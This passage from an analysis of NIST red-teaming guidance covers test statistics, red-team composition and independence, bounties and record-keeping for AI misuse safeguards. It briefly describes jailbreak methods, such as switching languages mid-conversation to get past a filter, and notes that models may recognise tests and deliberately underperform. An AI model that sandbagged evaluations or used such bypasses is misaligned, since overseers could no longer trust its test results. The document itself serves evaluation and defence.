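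The developer first checks that a failed attack would be evidence that the safeguards work. It gives a few people a copy of the chatbot without safeguards, and they obtain the full recipe within an hour, which shows that the chatbot can produce it. It also has ten testers attack an older version with a known weakness, and eight of them succeed. All thirty testers then fail against the new version.

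### What thirty failures support

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that 30 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^30, which is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate per attempt is below roughly 10%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", estimates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts. Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

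The 10% is an upper bound, so the true rate could be lower, even zero, but the developer can't assume that. A small chance of success on each attempt adds up to a large chance over many attempts. The attacker in the invented profile has time for five 40-hour attempts, and twenty such attackers could make a hundred.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that all 30 testers fail | Chance of at least one success in 5 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
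|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 5% | 39% | over 99% |
| 5% | 21% | 23% | over 99% |
| 2% | 55% | 10% | 87% |
| 1% | 74% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 0.5% | 10% |

If the true success rate were 2%, the developer's 30 attempts would more likely than not all fail, yet attackers who tried a hundred times would probably succeed at least once. Real attackers could do even better, since they can learn from their own failures and from one another.

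Larger tests soon require years of work. According to Kaur, an evaluator needs 299 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound down to 1%. At 40 hours each, that is nearly 12,000 hours, or about six years for one full-time tester. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such attempts.

Automated prompts are much cheaper, but they may not count as separate attempts. Many prompts in a test set are variations on a few templates, so a model that resists one will often resist similar ones. When human testers adapt as they go, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one attempt, however many messages it contains. If a single tester in the example had sent the chatbot 30 messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, the developer would have one failed attempt. The 95% upper bound would then be 95%, which is too high to be useful.

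The skill of the testers matters as much as the count. Kaur recommends using a "positive control", a model already known to have the dangerous ability, to measure how often the testing procedure succeeds when it should. The older, weaker chatbot has a similar role in the example. Suppose, as Kaur does, that a procedure would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold toward the acceptable model. If the procedure would instead succeed against the acceptable model 85% of the time, even five failures in a row shift the odds less than eightfold.

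That arithmetic complicates NIST's advice to make the red team's task easier. A team given too little help may fail against a weak safeguard, while a team given too much may defeat a good one. A developer can check for too little help by running the same procedure on an older model with a known weakness and seeing whether the team finds it. Checking for too much is harder because the developer would need a model it already knew was acceptably safe.

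### Expert assessment and uplift studies

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as a chatbot produces harmful content, which leaves open whether users could act on it. Appendix D of the NIST draft, on chemical and biological misuse, describes two methods that help answer that question.

In an expert assessment, specialists such as virologists examine the model's answers for accuracy and practical value. They may also hold open-ended conversations with the model while posing as a malicious actor. This overlaps with red teaming, but the experts mainly look for areas of concern and don't necessarily pursue one predetermined goal. NIST recommends a fixed format and consistent criteria because experts' opinions vary. Experienced scientists may also overlook how much a beginner would struggle with an answer that seems clear to them.

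An uplift study directly tests whether a model helps people by comparing those who use it with those who don't. NIST considers such studies generally more reliable than expert assessment as evidence of real-world ability. They can cover a single task on a computer, a plan for the whole process without physical work, or laboratory work. Laboratory studies give the fullest evidence but need the most money, time and safety precautions. Researchers would normally use a harmless biological agent as a proxy in them.

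The design of a study can easily hide an effect, and NIST gives several pieces of advice to prevent this:

- Recruit enough participants to rule out an improvement large enough to cause concern.
- Match their expertise to the threat profile, and test it at the start instead of relying on what they say about themselves.
- Let them practice with the model, and stop the groups from sharing information.
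- Give them as long as the attacker would have, or reduce the task in proportion.
- In laboratory work, allow several attempts, because people often improve markedly after their first failures.
- Look closely at the best performers as well as the average.

The last point matters because a model that barely helps most people may help a few a great deal, and a single capable attacker could cause a disaster.

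An uplift study mainly measures capability, so it belongs under Practice 4.1. If participants use the model with its safeguards on, the study measures capability and safeguards together, and a small improvement could mean either that the model has little relevant capability or that its safeguards blocked it from helping. A developer would need to test a version without safeguards to tell which.

Smaller companies may not be able to afford any of this. NIST suggests they instead compare the new model with an older one whose risks are better understood. If the older model has been through a laboratory study and the new one does much worse on questions about laboratory problems, the developer might conclude that the new model's risk is manageable. This works only if scores on the questions track what people can do in a laboratory. When different methods give conflicting results, NIST advises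 caution, since wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability could be the worse mistake.

### Testing for cyberattacks

Evaluators can test many cyber skills more directly than biological ones, because they can build a realistic target and let the model attack it without hurting anyone. Appendix E describes isolated networks, programs with planted flaws, and "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Software can score these tests automatically. Tests of social engineering (manipulating people) are less developed because they require human subjects.

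Capture-the-flag puzzles from student or professional competitions are popular benchmarks, but they are smaller and simpler than real systems, and each is designed to have a solution. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model can break into a real system, and NIST treats the puzzles mainly as a means of comparison. If a new model does worse on them than publicly available models, it is unlikely to be much better than those models at finding real flaws. If it fails at puzzles that experts solve quickly, it will probably fail at real tasks that take them much longer.

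How dangerous a given score is depends on the attack. A criminal who can test thousands of candidate attacks on a private copy of a program needs only one to work, so even a model that usually fails could help. Someone attacking a closely watched system may get only one chance and would need a far more reliable model. Appendix E therefore tells evaluators to consider how many tries an attacker would have and how much computing time the attacker would pay for.

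NIST also shows how developers might use a test result to estimate harm. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker could carry out the same operation in 80% of the time, and so attempt 25% more attacks. NIST adds that the real effect is unlikely to be this simple, since the extra targets might be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks might attract more criminals.

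NIST suggests red-teaming both the model's safeguards against cyber misuse and the company's own networks. The safeguard test is harder to score than in the dye example, because a security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same code, and the model is supposed to help the engineer. The red team and the developer need to agree beforehand on which kinds of help count as a failure.

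### How well the results predict misuse

Before presenting its practices, NIST admits that methods for testing safeguards are immature. Developers may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, expertise or equipment, and imitating an attack realistically can be too dangerous or unethical. Safeguards are often brittle, so a model that refuses a harmful request in one form may comply with it in another. There are few ways to judge whether a safeguard would be adequate in real conditions, and results on one task may not carry over even to a task that looks similar.

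Research from 2026 supports those doubts. According to Kaur, a test without failures sets an upper limit on the likely rate of harm only for the kinds of attempts tested. It sets no limit on how often attackers will succeed with other kinds of attempts, unless the developer can show how those relate to the ones tested.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries to see how different test prompts are from normal traffic. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 when compared with each other and less than 0.06 when compared with the real queries. This is expected because most users aren't attackers. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of them, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

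Kaur's harm rates are assumptions, so they don't show how risky a particular model is. The paper's sample-size calculations apply to any model, though, and they show that prompting a model provides little evidence about rare disasters. If a harm occurs in fewer than about 14 of every million attempts, even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure would not double the odds that a model has half that rate rather than the full rate. Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence for such harms.

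Using the same red team on two versions of a model may make them easier to compare, but the version with the lower success rate isn't necessarily safer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them, because the definitions differ or the grader is a poor judge of actual harm. A filter that makes a model refuse more often may lower the measured rate without making anyone safer, if the answers it blocks were useless anyway.

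Some models can recognize a test and deliberately do worse on it. Kaur points out that a positive control would then make a clean result look like stronger evidence than it is, because the control model may behave normally while the model under test holds back. NIST tells evaluators to get the model's best performance by fine-tuning and other means, which may help, but the recommendations under Practices 4.1 and 4.2 don't mention models that behave differently when they detect a test.

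Under Practice 4.1, developers compare their test results with real-world observations of similar models already in use, which is the most direct check on the tests. If a red team had failed to get past one of those models' safeguards and criminals later misused the model, the developer would know to distrust the test. If no real-world information exists, NIST suggests further tests on harmful or dual-use tasks in a realistic setting. Those tests also face the problem of imitating an attacker, so they only partly replace records of actual misuse.

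## Who should be on the red team, and how independent should it be?

Who carries out a test partly determines how closely it resembles real use or a real attack. The Profile recommends red teams that resemble the people who will use the system or be affected by it, while the misuse-risk draft recommends teams that can do what an attacker could do. Neither document gives much detail on how independent the team should be of the company whose model it tests.

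### People who know the setting

NIST links the quality of red-teaming results to the team's background and expertise. The Profile's appendix recommends teams that are diverse in demographics and profession, and that know the field and culture in which people will use the system. A hospital chatbot's red team might include nurses, elderly patients and Spanish speakers as well as a security engineer.

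Several suggested actions make this more specific. MP-1.2-001 calls for interdisciplinary teams of staff from "across the enterprise", with a wide range of skills, professions, demographic groups and lived experience. Participants in public feedback exercises should represent the system's actual users (MP-1.2-002). Under MS-1.3-001, the organization decides which groups matter for the setting. Under MS-1.3-002, it consults people who know the context of use "and/or" represent its population, so a hospital could follow that action by consulting doctors but no patients.

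A representative team may still be bad at finding problems that affect small groups. If 2% of the hospital's patients speak Vietnamese, a team of 50 chosen in proportion would have one Vietnamese speaker. To find out how the chatbot treats those patients, the hospital would have to recruit more Vietnamese speakers than their share of patients would give it. NIST doesn't discuss whether to recruit this way or suggest a team size.

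The Profile describes four kinds of red team. The first is drawn from members of the public who might use the system or encounter its outputs, and it can be more effective when it is large. The second is made up of specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity. The third combines the two, which is an option for a company that can't find enough specialists. Experts might, for example, check or rewrite prompts from members of the public. The fourth uses a generative AI system to do some of the attacking alongside people, which NIST notes can cost less than using people alone.

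### People who can break in

Under NIST's misuse-risk draft, the red team must be able to succeed at its task. Practice 4.2 lists four factors for choosing the team's members: expertise in the field, independence from the developer, diversity of perspectives, and no incentives that conflict with the team's goal.

These factors can conflict. The engineer who built a filter probably knows its weak points better than anyone, but isn't independent and may not want to see it fail. A university team has less at stake but may never have attacked a commercial chatbot. NIST doesn't rank the factors, so the developer decides which matters more.

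For some risks, there may be few people to choose from. NIST notes that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that a developer may have no access to the necessary experts. It suggests that government agencies coordinate work on sensitive risks in classified settings. A related action in the Profile, GV-2.1-004, is to involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks.

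### Whether testers' backgrounds change what they try

Recent studies give some support to the Profile's emphasis on diversity. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes a project in which people in the Global South red-teamed image generators. Their prompts covered 25 to 55 languages, depending on the dataset, against 21 in a comparison set called AdvNib. They also wrote more prompts entirely in languages other than English, while switching languages mid-sentence was more common in AdvNib (42.2% versus 20%). Religion was a more common subject in Arabic, Hausa and Kannada than in other languages.

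These figures show that local testers tried different things, but not how many harmful pictures a less diverse team would have missed. A company would want to know that before paying for a second team.

The people who write the prompts can also influence later tests, because developers reuse prompt collections. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) warns that most of these collections rely on English, and that harms to groups missing from the prompts, such as migrants or young people, may go unexamined. It cites research in which language models assigned speakers of African American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English. Testers who wrote only in standard English would be unlikely to notice this difference.

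In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied testers who had experienced the bias they were testing for. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom other Koreans often stereotype as less able. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce that stereotype. Many of the prompts came from the testers' own lives. One private tutor had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to imagine such a parent talking to a friend.

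The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. That success rate is hard to interpret. In 37 of the attempts, participants told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and a developer could reply that a prejudiced answer was what the user had requested. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether graduates of Seoul's universities would have found the same failures.

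It does show that the work can be hard on the people doing it. Participants reported much more distress after the task than before (Cohen's *d* was 1.08, a large effect by the usual standards), and they came away thinking that others valued their group less. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heartbeat or feelings of shame. Many participants also felt empowered by helping to protect others from biased AI. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers can't separate the effect of red teaming from that of answering questions about a painful subject.

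These reactions occurred even though Kim and colleagues screened out seven applicants at higher risk, let participants stop at any time, watched them for signs of distress, and offered counseling. The Profile includes some similar protections. MS-2.2-003 gives human subjects a way to withdraw, and MS-2.6-001 calls for assessing the health of people exposed to offensive or violent material during a system's training and maintenance. The latter doesn't mention red teamers, but a company that recruits people to find abuse directed at themselves should probably assess their health too.

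### Whether backgrounds change how people judge harm

Testers often have to decide whether an output is harmful, and people from different groups may disagree. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, to themselves and to others. Removing 350 items about sex or gender hardly changed the gap, so women's reactions to pictures of women probably don't explain it.

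Other differences between people can matter more than gender and ethnicity. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses a collection of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity. The researchers who compiled the collection found that religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most statistically significant effects on the scores. A company that balanced its red team only by gender and ethnicity might therefore overlook a difference that matters more for its product.

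Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier red-teaming study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. A company can therefore change its count of failures by changing who rates the conversations, though the difference doesn't prove that the group's members were right. Suppose ten people judge an answer and only one belongs to the group it insults. If she rates it as seriously harmful and the other nine see nothing wrong, a majority vote records no failure.

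Collecting more than one kind of judgment can keep such disagreements visible. NIST did this with annotators and testers in the ARIA pilot. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a dataset in which raters assessed how harmful an image was to themselves and, separately, to other people. The dataset also includes each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity, so a developer can check whether an average hides a strong reaction in one group.

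Demographic background probably matters less when an expert can check the answer. A chemist's age or religion shouldn't affect their judgment of whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work. So it is reasonable for NIST to emphasize representative testers in the Profile, where bias is a major concern, and skilled attackers in the misuse-risk draft. But the draft also covers sexual images made without the subject's consent, and people targeted by that abuse may know about methods that a security specialist would miss.

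### People compared with automated attackers

With automation, a small team can make many more attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a public site where people try to defeat AI systems. The 30 challenges had definite goals, such as extracting protected information, and the site could verify success automatically. The results below count each user's work on one challenge as a single case.

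| Approach | Share of cases in which the user solved the challenge |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 76.9% |
| Both, at different times | 63.1% |
| Any automation (the two rows above combined) | 69.5% |

Automation may account for only part of the 22-percentage-point gap in success rates. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program may have already been more skilled. The researchers also had to infer which sessions were automated. They first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used other methods to classify the rest. Someone who gave up after three tries therefore counted as a manual failure, so part of the gap may reflect persistence.

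Some people who used both approaches may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would leave this group with the harder cases, so their lower rate doesn't show that people hinder the software. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people working manually were often about five times faster when they succeeded. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and software carry out the thorough search. They work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible.

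*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) provides evidence for keeping people on the red team. Human and automated attackers both attempted 29 scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in each, although people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Counting one person's success as the group's favors large groups, but real attackers have the same advantage.

A red team that doesn't use automation may now be weaker than the attackers it represents, so a developer following Practice 4.2 should consider whether those attackers would automate their work. But a team that relies entirely on automation needs software that can recognize when an attack has succeeded. That is simple when the goal is to extract a hidden password and much harder when it is to elicit a stereotype that only some readers notice.

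### How little independence NIST asks for

The Profile's most specific rule on independence, MS-1.3-003, has the organization verify that people who conduct feedback exercises, including red teaming, are "not directly involved in system development tasks for the same GAI model". An employee who works on another model would qualify, even if she owned company stock and reported to the executive in charge of the launch. Measure 1.3, the subcategory the rule falls under, also accepts internal experts who weren't front-line developers.

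GV-3.2-001 calls for policies that support independent evaluations whose type and strength are proportional to the identified risks. It doesn't define "independent" or set a level of risk at which a company should bring in outsiders. The company also identifies the risks, so it can conclude that they are small and that a light review is enough.

GV-1.2-002 comes closer to recommending outside evaluators. It suggests policies for both "internal and external evaluations" of risky capabilities and safety measures, before and after deployment. But GV-4.1-002 lists red teaming and independent external evaluation as alternative examples, so a company could choose an internal red team. Because the Profile only suggests outside evaluation, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is wrong to state that the Profile, like the European Union's code of practice, requires independent external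 assessors under specified conditions.

The misuse-risk draft is no stricter. None of its twenty practices calls for an outside red team before release, and Practice 4.2 includes independence as only one factor in choosing a team. NIST expects third-party evaluators to "complement" the developer's own work and help hold developers accountable.

Weak independence is a bigger problem for the misuse-risk draft than for the Profile. If an internal team finds a flaw, the developer can reproduce it, so it hardly matters who found it. But if the team finds nothing and the developer uses that as evidence that its safeguards work, everyone else has to trust that the team tried hard to find flaws. Its members may be honest and skilled, but their employer can launch on time if they find nothing.

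The developer can reduce this conflict without hiring anyone. It could pay a bonus for every successful attack, or have the team report to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. Both would fit NIST's advice on incentives. An outsider would still need a way to check that the company had taken either step.

Companies' own plans also give outsiders a limited role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's commitment to have internal security teams do the testing, "supplemented by external experts". The reviewers gave it 10% for third-party replication of its safeguard tests, objecting that the plan left out the process, methods and expertise required and gave outsiders only a supplementary role. The same plan would be compatible with Practice 4.2.

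### Safe harbor and bounties

The misuse-risk draft gives outsiders a larger role after a model's release. Under Practice 6.4, developers publicly promise not to sue external safety researchers or restrict their accounts (a "safe harbor"), as long as the researchers act in good faith and follow the developer's vulnerability disclosure policy. That policy explains how to report flaws to the developer and the public, and how the developer will respond.

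This protection matters more to an uninvited researcher than to an invited red team, because she can look like an attacker. Without it, the company could close her account before anyone read her report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues to protect evaluators from lawsuits and account suspensions.

NIST also suggests giving vetted researchers versions of the model with fewer safeguards, so they can study what the model might do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Under Practice 6.5, the developer pays bounties to researchers who find flaws and report them according to the disclosure policy. Software companies already run similar programs for security bugs, and NIST recommends learning from those programs.

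These measures bring in people the developer didn't choose, who are in that respect more independent than an invited red team. The measures also let many people look for flaws, including some whose languages or interests the company wouldn't have thought of.

The developer still writes the disclosure policy, decides who passes vetting, and sets the size of the bounties. It could require researchers to stay silent until it has fixed a flaw, and a researcher who published earlier would lose the protection. NIST advises that the policy cover public disclosure but doesn't set a deadline after which a researcher may publish.

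A bounty program based on the draft also need not cover problems unrelated to misuse, such as confidently wrong medical advice, because NIST defines a "model flaw" as an issue that could lead to misuse. Both practices belong to Objective 6, which covers monitoring after deployment, so these outsiders may arrive too late to influence the release. If a model is available only through a website, the company can still add a filter or withdraw the model. Once the company has published the parameters, people have copies, and NIST acknowledges that the options for rolling back the release are severely limited.

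### Insiders, outsiders and control over the results

Insiders have practical advantages. They can test early versions, examine the filters, and talk to the engineers who built them. When they find a flaw, they can test the fix soon afterwards. Using insiders also means fewer people see dangerous material. The information and access that Practice 4.2 recommends for red teams are also easier to give to employees than to outsiders.

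Kennedy and colleagues summarize the common criticisms of in-house teams. These teams may know too much about the test to be properly blinded, may lack diversity, and may favor the developer's categories of harm over those that users would choose. More access doesn't solve these problems, because a team that knows every detail of a filter may still never ask whether the filter addresses the right harm.

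Outside evaluators often lack information about the model. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers have reportedly limited evaluators' access to such details, which makes it harder to reach a confident assessment. Companies also usually control the terms of outside evaluations, because they have agreed to them or paid for them.

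An external team is therefore not necessarily independent. A consultancy that earns most of its income from one developer may have more reason to please it than an internal team that reports to the board. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards used in other kinds of auditing, such as public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the audited company, and a waiting period before people move between auditor and client. It notes that AEF-1, a standard for evaluating advanced AI, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Disclosure may reveal a lot of conflicts, because many experts in the field hold shares in the companies concerned.

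In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, with privileges similar to employees'. These evaluators could have an insider's access and still judge independently. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the company and the evaluators agree before the review begins on which systems, information and staff the evaluators can reach, so that the company can't restrict access if the evaluators find something worrying. To protect its secrets, the company can log what the evaluators do, but the assessment may lose credibility if the company has too much control over their notes and records.

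For a model that could cause serious harm, it makes sense to use both insiders and outsiders. Insiders can start months before release and find the flaws that require detailed knowledge. Outsiders can then attack the version the company plans to release, with the same information as the insiders and enough time to influence the release decision. For a low-risk product, a few well-chosen users might be more valuable than a professional red team.

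Even evaluators with full access need to be free to report what they find. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the evaluations promised in September. A company may have good reason to withhold the details of a working attack, but if it can also suppress the conclusion that its safeguards failed, the public learns little more than it would from an internal red team.

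## What should be recorded, and what should happen to the findings?

People outside a red team can use its findings only if someone recorded what the team did. The second draft of AI 800-1 lists what to record about each exercise. The Profile has no such list, although several of its suggested actions concern record-keeping.

### What to record about each exercise

The documentation for Practice 4.2 has two parts. The first describes the exercise: the risks it addresses, the goal the developer gave the team, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, access and time the team had. The second is a high-level summary of the results, including how far the team succeeded and how it interprets the outcome.

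Suppose the developer in the invented dye example repeats its test on the chatbot's next version, and this time the test goes less well. Its record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risks addressed | A person with no training in chemistry gets instructions for making a toxic substance |
| Goal | Get at least eight correct steps of the ten-step dye recipe, which is a safe proxy |
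| Team and expertise | 30 outside testers: 12 with experience of defeating chatbot safeguards, 10 chemistry students, 8 with no relevant training |
| Resources | A paid account each and a written description of what the filter should block; no software for automating attacks |
| Access | The ordinary chat window, with all safeguards on |
| Time | 40 hours each |
| Level of success | 2 of 30 testers reached the goal, after 22 and 35 hours |
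| Team's own reading | Both got the recipe by switching languages partway through a conversation. Five others had found the same weakness but ran out of time. |

The last row changes how the row above it should be read. Two successes in 30 is about 7%, but the rate would have been 23% if the five other testers had finished. The attacker in the developer's threat profile has 200 hours, so the higher figure may be closer to the real danger. A manager who saw only the score would miss this, which is a good reason to ask the testers what they think the score means.

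The list omits the model's version and the number of attempts, although NIST leaves room for "any other relevant" characteristics. A developer should add both. Readers need the version to tell whether the record describes the product now on sale, and the number of attempts to work out how much a run of failures proves.

NIST also wants less detail about red teaming than about capability tests. Under Practice 4.1, the developer describes each evaluation well enough for someone else to reproduce it, including the prompts and settings. Human testers adapt as they go, so nobody could repeat their work exactly, and a full transcript of a successful attack would show other attackers what to do. The developer could still keep the transcripts in a restricted file, since its engineers will need them to check that a fix stops the attacks that worked.

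### Looser record-keeping in the Profile

Under GV-1.5-003, an organization should have a document retention policy that preserves the history of its testing and evaluation, but NIST doesn't specify which documents to keep or for how long. A company could keep a one-line result for each exercise, delete it after a year, and still have a retention policy. Under MS-2.8-002, the organization should also document the instructions it gave its red teamers, but no action in the Profile includes recording the team's expertise, time or access.

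The Profile is more specific about incidents. GV-4.3-002 suggests minimum fields for an incident report, such as the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. A hospital that followed both actions would have a template for recording a wrong drug dose that its chatbot gave a patient, but no template for the same error if a red team found it before launch.

Under action MS-1.1-009, an organization records each risk it can't measure quantitatively and explains why it can't, for example because the technology doesn't exist or the test would cost too much. The hospital's red team can count wrong doses but not the patients who will gradually stop asking their doctors questions. The hospital would still record that concern. NIST adds that organizations should include unmeasured risks in marginal risks, which seems to mean that they shouldn't treat an unmeasured risk as zero.

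### Who sees the record

In the misuse-risk draft, the same documentation can serve as an internal file or as material for outsiders. NIST suggests different amounts of disclosure for different readers:

| Reader | What to share | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The public (Practice 7.1) | Regular reports on test methods and results, safeguards, and how the company makes release decisions | Leave out details that would endanger the public or defeat the safeguards |
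| Other developers, deployers and firms in the supply chain (Practice 7.2) | At least as much detail as the documentation lists for each practice | Weigh openness against the risk of exposing sensitive data |
| Incident databases and other developers (Practice 7.3) | Verified reports of misuse, in a standard format | The developer defines which events to report |
| National security authorities | Documentation too sensitive for other readers | The developer decides what falls into this group |

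Under Practice 7.2, a competitor could therefore see all eight rows of the dye record, while the public might get a paragraph. Practice 6.3 includes a summary, for internal use only, of possible limitations in the tests and safeguards, possible deficiencies in the company's risk management, and errors in what it has disclosed. Outsiders would probably learn more from that summary than from a polished public report, but employees might be less candid if they expected outsiders to read it.

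For chemical and biological risks, Appendix D has its own lists of what a company might publish and what it might share with only a limited group. The first list includes the company's general method for building threat scenarios, the broad categories of attacker it considered, and how it chose its experts. The second includes the detailed scenarios, the risk estimates for each, any new route to harm that testers discovered, the steps for acquiring or spreading an agent, and information about specific pathogens. NIST warns that facts that look harmless separately may be dangerous in combination. It also warns that export controls and rules on dual-use research may restrict what a company can share.

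These lists partly conflict with Practice 7.2, which recommends sharing threat profiles with the public so that companies can pool their knowledge. Appendix D lists detailed threat profiles among the material to keep within a small group. A footnote to Practice 7.2 allows exceptions for sensitive material, so the sensible reading is that companies should publish the outline and protect the details. The dye developer could tell the public that it tested against an amateur with a paid account, that 2 of 30 testers succeeded, and that it then changed the filter. It could warn other developers about the language switching, since their chatbots may have the same weakness, and name the toxic substance only to government specialists.

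The two reasons Practice 7.1 gives for leaving out details of tests and safeguards are to protect public safety and to keep the safeguards effective. But the developer decides which details are dangerous, and a reader who notices a gap in a transparency report can't tell whether the developer left out dangerous information or a bad result. Practice 7.2 partly addresses this because its documentation includes a summary of who received information and what types they received. For cyber risks, NIST suggests that a company whose estimates are too sensitive to publish could still release its methods, data sources or open questions.

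The Profile contains less about disclosing test results. Under MG-4.2-001, an organization publishes reports on its systems' performance, the feedback it received and the improvements it made. A red team's findings could go into such a report, but NIST doesn't mention them there.

### From a finding to a release decision in the misuse-risk draft

Under Practice 2.2 of the draft, the developer plans, before testing, how it will decide about deployment and writes down "concrete steps to take" if later measurements suggest that its safeguards are inadequate. It is easier to be strict about a bad result before anyone has seen it. The plan doesn't bind the developer, however. Under Practice 2.1, the developer sets safeguards with its own risk tolerance in mind and may revise them if, for example, the model's expected benefits increase.

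The dye developer now has evidence that its filter can fail, so under Practice 5.1 it can't rely on the filter to stop the attacker in the threat profile. It might change the filter to translate every conversation into English before checking it.

Under Practice 5.2, a developer that adds safeguards should consider another red-team exercise with them in place. Replaying the two successful conversations is the quickest check, but it shows only that the new filter stops those two. New testers might find a different way through, perhaps one that the fix created. Suppose the developer therefore recruits 30 more people, and none of them finds a way through.

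Some misuse risk remains even with safeguards in place. NIST calls this residual risk, and judging it requires knowing the planned deployment as well as the test results. A chatbot available only to 500 chemists with verified identities presents less risk than the same chatbot available to 50 million anonymous customers. Publishing the model's parameters would raise the risk further, because users could remove the filter.

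If the developer still can't manage the risk adequately, Practice 5.3 is to decide whether to modify or delay the deployment. The developer could add safeguards, spend more time on a better estimate of the risk, or release the model to fewer people. A small release can also produce evidence about real use with little danger. Appendix B suggests starting with a limited audience and offering a model through a programming interface before publishing its parameters. If no practical safeguard is sufficient, it suggests the developer may need to change its development plan or delay developing the model.

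Gradual release lets a company learn from minor failures, such as rude jokes that get past a filter, but it is less suitable for the worst risks. NIST notes that chemical and biological misuse can be severe enough to require highly effective safeguards from the first deployment.

### How large a margin of safety?

Practice 5.3 also recommends considering a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk the developer estimates and the risk it anticipates in the real world. After release, attackers keep learning and sharing ways around safeguards and connecting the model to new tools, but the red team's findings include only what it knew when testing ended. NIST suggests a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks, but gives no size or formula.

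Adding a margin increases the number of attempts needed. As an invented example, suppose the dye developer will accept at most a 5% chance that a real attacker succeeds in a 40-hour attempt. If attackers were exactly as good as its red team, it would need 59 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. If it expected attackers to become twice as successful as its testers within a year of release, it would want the red team's rate to be below 2.5%, which would take 119 such attempts.

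| | Highest acceptable rate for the red team | Failed attempts needed | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 5% | 59 | 2,360 |
| Attackers become twice as successful | 2.5% | 119 | 4,760 |

The developer's 30 failures only support a limit of about 10%, which meets neither standard. The developer could pay for more testing or restrict the release to the verified chemists while it gathers evidence.

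The factor of two in this example is a guess, and any developer's margin will be partly guesswork. Recording the guess still helps, because a colleague or an auditor can then challenge it. The natural place to record it would be the documentation for Practice 5.3, which covers the basis for deciding that the developer had adequately managed the risk, including that the risk was within the organization's tolerance.

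### From a finding to a decision in the Profile

The Profile spreads its guidance on recording and using findings across its four functions. In its appendix, NIST advises organizations to analyze red-teaming results further before using them in decisions and policies. Suppose a hospital's red team gets a patient chatbot to recommend a dangerous drug dose in 12 of 300 attempts. That 4% rate doesn't estimate how often patients would get a dangerous answer, so the hospital would look for what the 12 conversations had in common and then try ordinary questions on the same subject.

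Under MS-2.3-003, the hospital shares the results with people such as those who can approve the release. Otherwise, a report could stay with the technical staff who commissioned it. The people in charge then compare the results with the hospital's own minimum thresholds as part of a "go" or "no-go" decision (GV-1.3-002). They also need a plan to halt development or deployment if the system poses an unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007).

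The Manage function covers what follows:

- **Risks within the hospital's tolerance.** The hospital documents the trade-offs, the decision process and the relevant test results, and considers releasing the system in stages (MG-1.3-001).
- **Risks beyond its tolerance.** The same action is to mitigate, transfer or avoid them. The hospital could add a dose checker, or stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses at all.
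- **Problems after launch.** The hospital sets criteria for switching the system off (MG-2.4-004) and escalates incidents that meet them to its risk managers (MG-2.4-002). It also has a procedure for fixing problems and gives the people concerned a timeline (MG-2.4-003).
- **Models from other companies.** The hospital decommissions or retrains a pre-trained model that performs outside its limits (MG-3.2-009). Few hospitals could retrain a supplier's model, so in practice they would have to switch it off or find another one.

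The Profile is more explicit than the misuse-risk draft about setting a threshold in advance, but less explicit about what to do between a failed test and the next decision, where the draft covers repeat testing, residual risk and a margin of safety. An organization could set its threshold under the Profile's GV-1.3-002, then use the draft's Practices 5.1 to 5.3 when a system does not meet it.

### No threshold, no deadline, no outside check

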